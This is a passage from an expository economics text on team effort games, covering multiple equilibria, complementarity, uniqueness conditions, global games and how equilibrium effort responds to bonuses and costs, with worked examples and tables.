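A larger team can have several equilibria over a much wider range of c/w. Suppose that each member has a separate task, which certainly succeeds if the member works and succeeds half the time otherwise, and that the project needs every task. With two members, there are several equilibria when c/w is between 0.25 and 0.5. With five, the range is from about 0.03 to 0.5. The lower limit falls because one person's work adds very little to the chance of success when the other four don't work. The upper limit stays the same because, when everyone else works, the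 last member's work raises that chance from a half to certainty in a team of any size.

In a very large group, the range of costs that allow more than one equilibrium can include almost every relevant cost. Vives describes people who each decide whether to adopt a technology. In one version, the benefit of adopting equals the share of people who adopt. If everyone faces the same known cost, universal adoption and no adoption are both equilibria for any cost between 0 and 1.

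When members differ, some may work in the higher equilibrium while others don't. Suppose three members have cost-to-reward ratios of 0.15, 0.18 and 0.6, and the chance of success is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 with zero, one, two or three workers. Nobody will work alone, since a first worker adds only 0.1, which is less than any member's ratio. If the first two members both work, each adds 0.2, which exceeds both their ratios. The third would then add 0.4, which is less than 0.6, so the third doesn't work. The only two equilibria are therefore nobody working and the first two working.

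### The weakest link

*A Simple Rational Expectations Keynes-type Model* (Bryant, 1983) uses a technology in which output depends on the lowest effort. Following Cooper and John's account, suppose each member receives an output equal to the minimum effort, and let ê be the common effort level at which a member no longer wants everyone to do more. If the lowest effort among the others is m, a member's best reply is m when m is below ê, and ê otherwise.

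Every common effort from 0 to ê is therefore an equilibrium. There are no others, because a member wastes any effort above the lowest colleague's. On the graph, the best reply runs along the diagonal from 0 to ê, so its slope there is 1. Because spillovers are positive, ê is the best of these equilibria for everyone.

The condition is even simpler when the cost per unit of effort is constant. Let member i's payoff be a·min(e₁, …, eₙ) − b·eᵢ. Every common effort is an equilibrium if b is less than a, and only zero is if b is greater than a. The notes for Vecon Lab's *Minimum Effort Coordination Experiment*, a classroom version of the game, give the same condition, that a unit of effort must cost less than an increment of effort is worth. As long as b is below a, the set of equilibria does not depend on b or the number of members, although it is presumably much harder for two hundred people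 than for two to trust that nobody will fall short.

The continuum of equilibria depends on the kink in the minimum function. With the smooth averages and the cost of ½eᵢ² considered earlier, the only equilibrium with positive effort is at ½, even if the average is very close to the minimum. For example, when ρ = −20, the best reply to a partner's effort of 0.3 is about 0.312, so a shared effort of 0.3 is not an equilibrium.

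For a real team, the difference between 0.3 and 0.312 may not matter much, because a member who stays at 0.3 loses only about 0.001 out of a payoff of 0.256. So the exact continuum is fragile, but many common effort levels are still approximate equilibria, where nobody can gain more than a trivial amount by changing their own effort.

### How often do complementary games have several equilibria?

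The three technologies make several equilibria look normal, but each has a particular structure. Drawing games at random is another way to judge how much complementarity contributes. Takahashi (2008), in *The number of pure Nash equilibria in a random game*, did this for two-player games and found that if best replies never fall as the other player's action rises, the expected number of pure equilibria becomes much larger as games grow.

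Complementarity does not guarantee more than one equilibrium, even in the smallest case, where two players each choose between low and high effort. Suppose that all payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, and consider only the games in which neither player's best reply falls when the other's effort rises. Each player's best reply is then to always choose low, always choose high, or copy the other. These three are equally likely for each player, which makes nine equally likely combinations. There are two equilibria if both players copy each other, and exactly one in each of the other eight combinations.

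The expected number of equilibria is therefore 10/9. The same calculation gives about 2.1 when each player has ten levels of effort, and about 6.3 when each has a hundred. Without the restriction to rising best replies, the expected number is always 1, because if each player has m levels, each of the m² profiles is an equilibrium with probability 1/m². Complementarity makes several equilibria more likely, especially when there are many levels of effort, but a small game with complementarities usually has only one.

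### Does having several equilibria imply complementarity?

A team can have several equilibria even if its efforts are substitutes. If the chances of success in the two-member project are changed to 10, 50 and 80 per cent, the first worker adds 40 percentage points and the second adds 30. When c/w is between 0.3 and 0.4, exactly one member works in equilibrium, and it could be either of them. There are two equilibria, but neither is symmetric, so this does not contradict Cooper and John.

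In this game, as in other two-person games of substitutes, reversing the order of one member's choices turns the substitutes into complements. *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities* (Echenique 2001, final version 2004) proves the much more general result that every game with at least two pure equilibria has complementarities under some order.

The proof takes any two equilibria and ranks one below every other profile and the other above every other profile, leaving the remaining profiles unranked against each other. This order is a complete lattice, because any two unranked profiles have the bottom equilibrium as their meet and the top equilibrium as their join. Best replies also rise in this order. If one profile is lower than another, then either the lower one is the bottom equilibrium or the higher one is the top equilibrium. Each equilibrium is a best reply to itself, so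 in the first case the lower profile has a best reply that lies below any reply to the higher one, and in the second case the higher profile has a best reply that lies above any reply to the lower one.

Echenique's order ranks whole strategy profiles, whereas the usual theory starts from a separate order on each member's strategies. Suppose three people share a chore that needs only one of them, so each wants to do it only if neither of the others does. There are three equilibria, one for each person who might do it. As explained earlier, reversing the order of some members' choices cannot turn three mutual substitutes into complements. Echenique's order can rank "only the first person works" at the bottom and "only the second person works" at the top, but a higher profile then doesn't mean more effort.

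A finite game with one equilibrium and unique best replies has complementarities under some order exactly when the players reach the equilibrium from every starting point by repeatedly switching to their best replies. Even some zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, meet this condition. The game between the apprentice and the expert who can never agree about Saturday does not have complementarities under any order. If it did, Tarski's theorem would guarantee a pure equilibrium, but their best replies cycle through all four profiles forever.

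Echenique also shows that, leaving aside ties in payoffs, every two-player game with two choices each either has complementarities or has no pure equilibrium. A later version of the paper shows that, apart from special cases, finite two-player games with an ordinal potential also have complementarities. An ordinal potential is a single function that rises whenever a player gains by changing their own strategy. A team with fixed, positive shares has such a function, as shown in the argument for existence with substitutes. Such a team with two members and a finite number of effort levels will therefore nearly always have complementarities in this broad sense, even when each member works less if the other works more.

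Complementarity under some order therefore predicts very little. A standard result is that several kinds of learning and the removal of dominated strategies lead to outcomes between the lowest and highest equilibria. In Echenique's order, these equilibria are the lowest and highest of all profiles, so the result rules out no profile.

Choosing a cleverer order on the profiles does not always help. Suppose two colleagues want to use the same software and have two options. If their choices differ, each one's best reply is to switch, which leads to the other mismatched profile. If one mismatched profile were ranked above the other, the best reply to the higher one would be the lower one, so best replies would not rise with the profile. The two mismatched profiles must therefore be unranked, which makes the two equilibria the lowest and highest profiles.

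Vives and Vravosinos agree that most games have complementarities if an analyst may choose the order after finding the equilibria, but they consider this of little practical use. In a team effort game, the natural order ranks more effort above less, and the analyst can fix it before looking at the equilibria. The claim that efforts are complements then restricts how members can behave. It implies, for example, that a member whose best reply is always unique never responds to extra work from the others by doing less.

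How the equilibrium changes with circumstances can also limit the choice of order. Echenique gives an abstract example, which we can put in terms of pay. Suppose we want an order in which a pay rise raises the best reply to every profile. If the rise moves the equilibrium from e to e′, the order must rank e′ above e. But if the same rise changes the best reply to some other profile from e′ to e, the order must also rank e above e′. No order can do both, so this behaviour contradicts complementarity between pay and effort however the profiles are ranked.

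Economists have developed tests for complementarity based on what people choose. Quah and Shirai (2015), in *A revealed preference theory of monotone choice and strategic complementarity*, ask which patterns of choice are consistent with a preference that makes a person's choices rise with a parameter, and extend the analysis to games. Vives and Vravosinos describe a test by Aradillas-López and Gandhi that uses how players' actions vary together and remains valid when there are several equilibria.

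Strategic complementarity can differ between participants in the same market. A study of Belgian manufacturers by Amiti and colleagues, summarised by Vives and Vravosinos, found strong strategic complementarities in large firms' prices and none in small firms' prices. The order was simply from lower to higher prices, so the data could have contradicted the theory, as they did for small firms.

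## What leaves a team with only one equilibrium?

A supermodular team has only one equilibrium exactly when its lowest and highest equilibria are the same profile. We can therefore prove uniqueness by assuming that the two differ and deriving a contradiction. The contradiction is easiest to derive when complementarity is weak.

### Weak complementarity

Suppose that a member's marginal payoff responds more to their own effort than to everyone else's efforts together:

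−∂²uᵢ/∂eᵢ² > Σⱼ≠ᵢ ∂²uᵢ/∂eᵢ∂eⱼ for every member i, at every profile.

Economists call this a dominant diagonal condition. Milgrom and Roberts use it to show that several standard pricing games have only one equilibrium, and their proof works for teams too.

Let l be the lowest equilibrium and h the highest, and suppose they differ. Let i be the member whose effort differs most between the two. As efforts move in a straight line from l to h, member i's own increase lowers their marginal payoff, and the others' increases raise it. Nobody's effort rises by more than member i's, so by the condition the first effect is larger, and member i's marginal payoff is lower at h than at l. But member i works more than the minimum at h, so their marginal payoff there can't be negative, or they would cut back. They work below full capacity at l, so their marginal payoff there can't be positive, or they would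 work more. Their marginal payoff therefore can't be lower at h than at l, which is a contradiction.

The team with start-up costs satisfies the condition if we drop the fixed cost of 0.08. Each payoff is then

0.6·e₁·e₂ + 0.2·eᵢ − ½·eᵢ².

A member's own effect is 1 and the partner's effect is 0.6. Each member's best reply is 0.2 + 0.6eⱼ, and in the only equilibrium both choose an effort of 0.5. With the fixed cost, the team also had an equilibrium at zero effort. The condition doesn't rule out that equilibrium because it applies only to smooth payoffs.

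When the condition holds, best replies also contract. If no colleague's effort changes by more than d, a member's best reply changes by at most q·d, where q is the largest ratio of the others' combined effect to the member's own effect. In this example q is 0.6, so each round of replies cuts the distance to equilibrium by at least 40 per cent.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the team with payoffs 0.4·e₁·e₂ − (1/3)·eᵢ^(3/2), the only equilibrium is at zero, even though the condition fails at full effort, where the own effect is 0.25 and the partner's is 0.4.

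### Strong complementarity with a head start

Even a team whose best replies have a slope above one can have a single equilibrium. In Weber's model of two-person tasks, a worker's effort raises the chance of success even if the teammate does nothing. With efforts between 0 and ē, the best reply is

min{ē, (1 + t·eⱼ)/cᵢ},

where t is the strength of complementarity and cᵢ measures the worker's cost of effort. Weber proves that the equilibrium is unique for any positive costs.

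The proof compares efforts by ratio. Suppose there were two equilibria, and the largest proportional increase in any worker's effort from the lower to the higher was a doubling. That worker's teammate at most doubles their own effort, so t·eⱼ at most doubles. The 1 stays the same, so the worker's best reply less than doubles, which contradicts the assumption that their effort doubles. The same reasoning rules out any other factor above 1.

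For example, let t = 0.9, c = 0.8 for both workers and ē = 10. Each worker's best reply is 1.25 + 1.125eⱼ, up to the limit of 10. Its slope exceeds 1 before the limit, but the best reply is higher than the other worker's effort whenever that effort is below 10, so the only equilibrium has both workers at 10.

### Two partners with Cobb–Douglas output

Concave output can also make the equilibrium unique. Bang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Using Monotonicity Restrictions to Identify Models with Partially Latent Covariates*, prove this for two partners who produce

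F = A·e₁^α₁·e₂^α₂,

a Cobb–Douglas function, with positive exponents that add up to at most 1. Efforts can be any non-negative numbers, such as hours. Partner i earns a wage wᵢ per unit of effort and receives a share θᵢ, between 0 and 1, of the profit that remains after both wages. Effort costs them ½cᵢeᵢ². The payoff is

θᵢ·(F − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂) + wᵢeᵢ − ½cᵢeᵢ².

The cross-derivative of F is positive, so the game is supermodular and has a lowest equilibrium l and a highest equilibrium h. The wage ensures that each partner does some work even if the other does none, so the first-order condition holds at both:

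θᵢ·Fᵢ + (1 − θᵢ)·wᵢ = cᵢeᵢ.

1. Write dᵢ for hᵢ − lᵢ. Subtracting the condition at l from the condition at h removes the wage and leaves Fᵢ(h) − Fᵢ(l) = (cᵢ/θᵢ)·dᵢ.
2. Multiply each partner's equation by dᵢ and add the two. The right side becomes (c₁/θ₁)·d₁² + (c₂/θ₂)·d₂², which is positive if l and h differ.
3. The left side becomes d₁·[F₁(h) − F₁(l)] + d₂·[F₂(h) − F₂(l)]. This is the change in the slope of F along the straight line from l to h, and it can't be positive because F is concave when the exponents add up to at most 1.

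The two sides can be equal only if l and h are the same.

The proof covers cases where the dominant diagonal condition fails. The earlier square-root team, with payoffs √(e₁·e₂) − ½eᵢ², has this output function with exponents of ½. When one member's effort is 0.5 and the partner's is 0.01, the first member's marginal payoff responds about three times as strongly to the partner's effort as to their own, so the condition fails there. Without a wage, this team has equilibria at 0 and ½. If it pays a wage of 0.2 out of output before sharing the rest, the best reply to an idle partner rises to 0.1, and the only equilibrium is at 0.6.

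The result extends to any team with fixed, positive shares, smooth concave output and smooth, strictly convex costs. As explained earlier, the sum F − Σ cⱼ/θⱼ, where cⱼ is now member j's total cost, rises whenever a member gains by changing effort alone. Every equilibrium satisfies the first-order conditions for the sum's maximum, and only one profile can do so because the sum is strictly concave under these assumptions. Smoothness matters because the square-root and weakest-link teams have their extra equilibria exactly where output isn't smooth. The square-root function has no derivative when both efforts are zero, and the weakest-link function has a kink wherever the two efforts are equal.

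Bang and colleagues applied a statistical method that requires a unique equilibrium to a 2000 survey of American pharmacists. Their preferred estimates of the exponents for managers' and employees' hours are 0.16 and 0.05 in independent pharmacies, and 0.69 and 0.25 in chains. Both pairs sum to less than 1, but another pair of estimates for chains sums to about 1.23.

With quadratic costs and a wage, the equilibrium is unique even then, by the ratio argument. Suppose there are two equilibria, and partner 1, whose effort rises by the larger proportion between them, doubles their effort. Partner 2 at most doubles theirs, so partner 1's marginal product rises by a factor of at most 2^(α₁+α₂−1), which is no more than 2 if the exponents add up to at most 2. The wage doesn't change, so partner 1's marginal benefit of effort less than doubles while their marginal cost doubles.

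### Networks of collaborators

In larger teams, members often work closely with only a few of the others. A common model gives member i the payoff

aᵢyᵢ − ½yᵢ² + λ·Σⱼ gᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ,

where yᵢ is effort or output, aᵢ is the member's own productivity, gᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j collaborate and 0 otherwise, and λ is the strength of each link. The best reply is aᵢ plus λ times the collaborators' total. Substituting the best replies into one another repeatedly gives a series in which a member's output depends on their own productivity, then on their collaborators' productivity, then on that of their collaborators' collaborators, and so on.

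The series converges if λ·v(G) is less than 1, where v(G) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links. v(G) measures how strongly changes feed back through the network. If n people all collaborate with one another, it is n − 1, or 9 for a team of ten. It is only 3 if one of the ten collaborates with the other nine and they have no links among themselves.

Suppose that λ is 0.2 in the second network and everyone's own productivity is 1. The dominant diagonal condition fails for the person at the centre, because nine links of 0.2 add up to 1.8. But λ·v(G) is 0.6, so there is only one equilibrium, in which the central person produces 4.375 and each of the others produces 1.875.

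Balzer and Benlahlou (2026), in *Strategic Interactions in Science and Technology Networks*, apply a version of this model to cancer researchers, who can write papers, develop patented inventions or do both. Each activity has its own network and its own link strength. A parameter β, between −1 and 1, measures how work on one activity changes the marginal cost of the other. The equilibrium is unique if λ·v(G) is less than 1 − |β| in both networks. This condition requires links that are weak relative to the convexity of individual costs, and weaker still when the two activities affect each other more. If β is positive, the activities compete and the game isn't supermodular, but the result still holds.

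Using data on cancer publications and patents, Balzer and Benlahlou find that output rises with a person's centrality in the network, as the model predicts. More scientific output also raises a person's inventive output, but they detect no effect in the other direction. They estimate the two effects separately, whereas the theoretical model uses a single β for both directions and so does not allow for this difference.

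If λ·v(G) is 1 or more, the successive rounds of responses in the one-activity model do not add up to a finite total. A connected network whose members have positive productivity then has no equilibrium unless output has an upper limit. With a limit, there is exactly one equilibrium however strong the links are, by the ratio argument. If λ is 0.4 in the ten-person network and nobody can produce more than 10, the central person produces 10 and the others produce 5 each.

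### Why a unique equilibrium makes the game dominance solvable

An effort is strictly dominated if some other effort gives the member a higher payoff whatever the others do. A game is dominance solvable if repeatedly removing such efforts leaves each member with only one effort. Milgrom and Roberts prove that every supermodular game with a unique pure equilibrium is dominance solvable.

Let b be a member's largest best reply when all the others work at full capacity. Any effort above b then gives a lower payoff than b. By increasing differences, going above b adds no more to the payoff when the others work less, so b strictly dominates every higher effort. Similarly, the smallest best reply when the others exert zero effort strictly dominates every lower effort.

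Once everyone has ruled out these efforts, the same argument applies to the range that remains. Its limits follow the two sequences of best replies that start from zero and full effort, and these converge to the lowest and highest equilibria. With the best reply 0.2 + 0.6eⱼ, the remaining efforts are:

| Round | Lowest effort left | Highest effort left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
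| 2 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.392 | 0.608 |
| 10 | 0.497 | 0.503 |

A unique pure equilibrium in a supermodular game therefore rules out mixed equilibria too, since nobody plays a strictly dominated effort in any equilibrium. The members can reach it without starting from correct beliefs about one another's efforts, but they have to know one another's payoffs and trust one another to reason through many rounds, which people in laboratory games may not do.

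Without complementarity, a game can have a unique equilibrium and still not be dominance solvable. In the first part-day version of the game between the apprentice and the expert, the payoffs are xy and −xy, and the only pure equilibrium is for each to work half a day. But no choice is strictly dominated, because every choice gives the same payoff when the other person works half a day.

Milgrom and Roberts apply their result to a team of managers who all receive the firm's profit as their payoff. The firm's best plan is always an equilibrium, because no manager can raise profit by changing only their own decision. If it is the only equilibrium, managers who adjust their decisions separately will reach it under a wide range of learning rules. In most teams, the only equilibrium can still have too little effort because members free ride.

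### Private information about costs

So far, members have known one another's payoffs. If a member's cost is private, a strategy is a rule that assigns an effort to each possible cost. More generally, the rule assigns an effort to each type, where a member's type is everything that member privately knows. One rule is higher than another if it assigns at least as much effort to every type, and more to some.

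Vives showed in his 1990 article that the order results carry over to these rules. If the game is supermodular for every combination of types, it is also supermodular when types are private, because an expected payoff is a weighted average of payoffs and averaging preserves increasing differences. The game with private types therefore has a lowest and a highest equilibrium, and nobody randomises in either, even with infinitely many types.

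In *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities* (2007), Van Zandt and Vives add two conditions under which a member's effort never falls as their type rises, in both the lowest and the highest equilibrium. A member with a higher type must have at least as much to gain from extra effort, and must consider high types more likely among the others. In a team, a higher type could be a lower cost, and the second condition would hold if costs tend to be low for everyone at once. Effort may sometimes fall with type in other equilibria, but these lie between the lowest and the highest, so if those two coincide, no others exist.

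Vives illustrates this with a version of the earlier technology-adoption example in which each person knows only their own cost. We can read the choice as whether to join a large project. Joining brings a benefit of γ times the share of people who join, and staying out brings nothing. Costs are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and any two people's costs have correlation ρ, where 0 ≤ ρ < 1.

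By the result of Van Zandt and Vives, people follow a cutoff in the lowest and highest equilibria, joining if their cost is at most some level k. Someone whose cost is exactly k expects another person's cost to be normal with mean ρk + (1 − ρ)μ and variance σ²(1 − ρ²). They therefore expect the share of people who join to be

Φ(√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))·(k − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In equilibrium this person is indifferent, so γ times this share equals k. As k rises, the right side of that equation rises one for one. The left side is steepest at k = μ, because the standard normal density is highest at zero, where it equals 1/√(2π). There is therefore only one cutoff if

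γ·√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))/√(2πσ²) < 1.

The table shows the cutoffs for γ = 1 and μ = ½.

| σ | ρ | Left side of the condition | Equilibrium cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.99 | 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium is unique if the benefit depends little on how many join, if costs vary widely, or if costs are highly but not perfectly correlated. According to Vives, all three weaken the complementarity between people's cutoffs. When the correlation is just below 1, a person at the cutoff knows that the others' costs are close to their own but has almost no idea whether they are higher or lower. That person expects about half of the others to join wherever the cutoff is, so the only possible cutoff is close to γ/2. If costs are perfectly correlated, everyone knows everyone else's cost, and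 the two equilibria of the earlier version return.

### Global games

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) used the same idea to choose between equilibria. In a global game, each player privately observes the payoffs with a small error. Carlsson and van Damme showed that in games with two players and two actions each, repeatedly removing dominated strategies leaves a single outcome as the errors shrink to zero.

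In the two-member work-or-shirk team, a member's work adds 0.2 to the probability of success if the colleague shirks and 0.5 if the colleague works. Let x be the cost of working divided by the reward for success. If both members know x, there are two pure equilibria when x is between 0.2 and 0.5. Now suppose that each member starts with little idea of x and then sees only a private estimate that is within 0.01 of it.

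A member whose estimate is below 0.2 works whatever the colleague does. A member whose estimate is just above 0.2 also works. The colleague's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so the chance that it is below 0.2 and the colleague works is nearly one half. The expected gain from working, as a share of the reward, is therefore at least about ½·0.5 + ½·0.2 = 0.35, which exceeds the cost. If the errors are uniformly distributed, this first step shows that members work at all estimates below about 0.214. Working then becomes worthwhile at slightly higher estimates, and the same reasoning repeats up to 0.35.

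The same process runs downwards from 0.5, above which shirking is always better. A member with an estimate just below 0.5 expects the colleague to shirk with probability of at least about one half, so working is worth at most about 0.35 and the member shirks. The two processes meet at 0.35. Each member therefore works if their estimate of x is below 0.35 and shirks if it is above. Smaller errors shorten each step, but the processes still meet at 0.35.

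In general, the process selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is the one with the larger product of the members' losses from deviating alone. In the earlier example, with a reward of 1,000 and a cost of 300, a member who deviates alone loses 200 from both working and 100 from both shirking, so working is risk-dominant. If the members' costs differ and both cost-to-reward ratios are between 0.2 and 0.5, working is risk-dominant when the average of the two ratios is below 0.35.

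The selected equilibrium need not be the better one. When the cost is 400, each member would get 400 if both worked and 100 if both shirked, but both shirk because x is 0.4.

For a team of n identical members, the cutoff is (pₙ − p₀)/n, where pₖ is the probability of success with k workers. A member at the cutoff has no reason to think their estimate ranks anywhere in particular, so they consider any number of working colleagues from 0 to n − 1 equally likely. The expected effect of their own work is then the average of what the first, second and later workers add. In the earlier example where each member has a separate task, the cutoff is 0.375 with two members but only about 0.19 with five. With identical errors and no other information, larger teams of this kind therefore shirk at some costs where smaller teams would work.

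A similar chain reaction can occur without errors about payoffs. In a coordination example by Weber, people know their partners' returns but use another group's average to judge how likely a partner from that group is to invest. The pair with the highest returns invests regardless, which raises the averages and persuades the next pair to invest, and so on until everyone does.

### What the selection depends on

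The process can start only if an action is sometimes dominant. If the members of the work-or-shirk team are certain that x is between 0.25 and 0.45, neither action is ever dominant, so always working and always shirking both remain equilibria. Normally distributed costs avoid this problem in Vives's example, because a few people always have costs below zero or above γ.

The errors must also be private. If both members see the same estimate, however inaccurate, each knows what the other has seen, and they can again coordinate on either equilibrium. Whether only one equilibrium is left depends on how precise the private estimates are compared with what everyone already knows. If the members had good earlier information about x, and their private estimates were much less precise than that information, several equilibria might remain.

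With more than two levels of effort, selection can be harder. Golden's *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (July 2026) builds on a theorem from a 2025 working paper by Veiel. The theorem covers two-player supermodular games with single-peaked payoffs and errors that can affect every payoff separately. It states that vanishing errors fail to leave a unique outcome exactly when the game has a certain kind of better-response cycle. In such a cycle, the players take turns changing their actions, each change benefits the player who makes it, and they eventually return to where they started.

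Golden proves that no two-player game with strictly increasing differences has a cycle of four moves, like the one between the apprentice and the expert. If the first player gains by working harder and the second responds by working harder too, the first player's move becomes even more worthwhile, so the first player will not reverse it. If the second player instead responds by working less, the second player would have even more reason to work less once the first cut back, and so will not reverse that move. The shortest possible cycle has six moves and requires at least three actions per player.

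A game has no cycles of any length if each player's payoff is a function of their own action multiplied by a function of the other player's action. Golden calls these rank-one payoffs. A team with payoffs eᵢ·(eⱼ − k), where k is a constant cost per unit of effort, has this form. Small changes to the payoffs don't create a cycle if no player was indifferent between two actions to begin with. But Golden gives a game with three actions per player and slightly more complicated (rank-two) payoffs that has a cycle of six moves.

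A team with a convex effort cost falls outside the rank-one class. But if the team has fixed, positive shares, the sum F − Σ cⱼ/θⱼ rises whenever a member changes their own effort and benefits from it, so a series of such changes can never return the members to where they started. If Veiel's theorem is correct, small private errors then select a unique outcome in every two-member team of this kind with single-peaked payoffs, strictly increasing differences and a finite number of effort levels. Cycles remain possible when members value output differently or compete for a prize.

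## How do equilibrium efforts respond to pay, cost and productivity?

If a change in pay, cost or technology makes extra effort more worthwhile for every member of a supermodular team, the lowest and highest equilibria rise or stay the same. Equilibria between them may fall. How far effort moves depends on how strongly the members respond to one another.

### The comparative-statics theorem

Let t be a number that affects payoffs, such as the size of a bonus. Milgrom and Roberts add one condition to those for a supermodular game: with the others' efforts held fixed, a member's gain from moving to a higher effort must not fall as t rises. For smooth payoffs this means

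∂²uᵢ/∂eᵢ∂t ≥ 0 for every member i.

The lowest and highest equilibria then never fall as t rises. The proof combines two results from the existence argument.

1. By Topkis's monotonicity theorem, with t in the role of the others' efforts, each member's smallest and largest best replies to a given profile do not fall when t rises.
2. By Tarski's theorem, the highest equilibrium is the least upper bound of all profiles e to which the largest best replies are at or above e. A profile that meets this condition still meets it at a higher t. The set of such profiles can therefore only grow, and its least upper bound cannot fall.
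3. The lowest equilibrium is the greatest lower bound of all profiles e to which the smallest best replies are at or below e. This set can only shrink as t rises, so its greatest lower bound cannot fall either.

Lippman, Mamer and McCardle showed in 1987 that some equilibrium rises with the parameter when each player always has a single best reply. Sobel independently proved a version that allows several best replies, for strategies that consist of numbers. Milgrom and Roberts proved, for more general strategies, that the lowest and highest equilibria rise. All strategies that survive repeated removal of dominated strategies lie between these two equilibria, so the bounds on the surviving strategies rise too.

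### Which changes qualify?

A bonus per unit of effort raises everyone's marginal payoff from effort by the same amount. A proportional cut in the cost of effort also raises marginal payoffs, as does an increase in A when output is A·G(e₁, …, eₙ) and G rises with every member's effort. A flat wage doesn't change the marginal payoff from effort, so it leaves the equilibria of this model unchanged.

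The theorem doesn't guarantee that effort will rise. For example, in the earlier team where each member receives k·e₁·e₂ and no bonus, the lowest equilibrium stays at zero effort no matter how large k is.

Better technology can reduce effort. In the two-member work-or-shirk team, the project succeeds with probability 10, 30 or 80 per cent when zero, one or two members work. If the cost of working is 0.4 times the reward for success, both working and both shirking are equilibria. A backup system that rescues 30 per cent of failed projects raises the chances of success to 37, 51 and 86 per cent, but it cuts the second worker's contribution from 50 to 35 percentage points. That contribution is worth only 0.35 times the reward, which is less than the cost of working, and the only equilibrium is now for both members to shirk. If both worked before, the team's chance of success falls from 80 to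 37 per cent.

### A larger bonus in the team with three equilibria

In the team with equilibria at 0.01, 0.16 and 1, each member earns a bonus of 0.04 per unit of effort. With a bonus of b, the best reply to a partner's effort e is

min{1, 4(e + b)²}.

Solving for the equilibria below full effort as before gives

√e = (1 ± √(1 − 16b))/4.

Raising the bonus to 0.0525 makes √(1 − 16b) equal to 0.4, so √e is 0.15 or 0.35. The lowest equilibrium effort rises from 0.01 to 0.0225, and the middle one falls from 0.16 to 0.1225. Full effort is still the best reply to full effort, so the highest equilibrium effort stays at 1.

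The usual calculus method, based on the implicit function theorem, follows one equilibrium at a time. If r(e, b) is the best reply to a common effort e, differentiating the equilibrium condition e = r(e, b) gives

de/db = r_b/(1 − r_e),

where r_b is the direct effect of the bonus on the best reply and r_e is the slope of the best reply. At a bonus of 0.04, both are 0.4 in the lowest equilibrium and 1.6 in the middle one, so the two equilibria move at rates of about 0.67 and −2.67 per unit of bonus. For an increase of 0.0125, these rates predict equilibria at about 0.018 and 0.127, reasonably close to the exact values.

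Escobar (2024), in *Comparative statics in strategic form games*, notes that this method needs differentiable payoffs and works only for small changes. The order-based method has neither restriction. According to Milgrom and Roberts (1994) in *Comparing Equilibria*, it also works when there are several equilibria and some of them do not vary smoothly.

In the team with start-up costs, each member pays a fixed cost of 0.08 for doing any work, and the equilibrium efforts are 0 and 0.5. Lowering the fixed cost makes starting work more attractive and does not affect the choice between two positive efforts, so the theorem applies. A member whose partner is idle can earn at most 0.02 before the fixed cost, by working at 0.2. As the fixed cost falls from 0.08 to 0.02, neither equilibrium moves. Below 0.02 the equilibrium at zero disappears and both members work at 0.5, a jump that could not be predicted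 from derivatives at either equilibrium.

### The multiplier

When everyone's bonus rises, each member first responds to the bonus itself and then to the others' extra effort. Suppose that the first response is d and that the slope of the best reply, when all the others change their effort together, is ρ. The second round of responses adds ρd, the third adds ρ²d, and so on. If ρ is between 0 and 1, the total is

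d/(1 − ρ).

The factor 1/(1 − ρ) is the multiplier. It is exact for small changes but only approximate for larger ones, because the slope changes along the way. When the bonus rises from 0.04 to 0.0525, a member whose partner stays at 0.01 would raise their effort only to about 0.0156. The members' responses to each other account for the rest of the rise to 0.0225.

| Bonus | Lowest equilibrium | Slope there | Multiplier | Middle equilibrium |
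|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.67 | 0.16 |
| 0.0525 | 0.0225 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.1225 |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.09 |
| 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 1 | no finite value | 0.0625 |

The bonus increases in the table get smaller at each step, but each one after the first raises effort by more than the one before. The last 0.0025 of bonus raises effort by more than the first 0.04.

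Cooper and John study a change that directly affects only one player. At a stable equilibrium, the group's total effort changes by 1/(1 − ρ) times that player's direct response, whatever the size of the group. With two members and a slope ρ of 0.4, a bonus that would directly raise member 1's effort by 1 unit raises it by about 1.19 units in equilibrium and the partner's by about 0.48.

If efforts are substitutes, ρ is negative and the multiplier is less than 1. In the free-riding team, where the slope is −⅓ and both members start at ½, a bonus of 0.2 for member 1 raises that member's effort to 0.65 and lowers the partner's to 0.45. If the efforts were complements, the theorem would rule out the partner's decline.

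Escobar gives a condition that can replace complementarity when the change in payoffs is large. Each member's marginal payoff must be higher after the change, with the others working more, than it was before the change, with the others working less. A big enough increase in a contest's prize can satisfy this condition, even though contestants' best replies may rise with their rivals' efforts over some ranges and fall over others. In the free-riding team, paying both members a bonus of more than ¼ guarantees an equilibrium in which both work more. The condition is stricter than necessary here, because any bonus paid to both members raises both efforts.

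### Why the middle equilibrium moves the wrong way

The rate r_b/(1 − r_e) is negative when the slope r_e is above 1. An equilibrium with such a slope is also unstable, as Cooper and John note, because each round of replies magnifies a small disturbance. The middle equilibrium has a slope of 1.6, so it falls when the bonus rises, and a team is unlikely to stay there.

Echenique (2002) proved a much more general version of this link in *Comparative Statics by Adaptive Dynamics and the Correspondence Principle*. Suppose a team is in equilibrium when t rises. The members' largest best replies to their current efforts are now at or above those efforts, and so are all later replies if members keep choosing the largest. If payoffs are continuous, the team settles at an equilibrium at least as high as the old one. Now suppose an equilibrium falls continuously as t rises. After a small increase in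 t, the new equilibrium is just below the old one, but a team that starts at the old one moves up, away from the new one. The falling equilibrium is therefore unstable.

If the bonus rises to 0.0525 while a team is in the middle equilibrium at 0.16, its efforts in successive rounds are about 0.18, 0.22, 0.29, 0.47 and 1. The team reaches full effort even though the higher bonus lowers the middle equilibrium to 0.1225.

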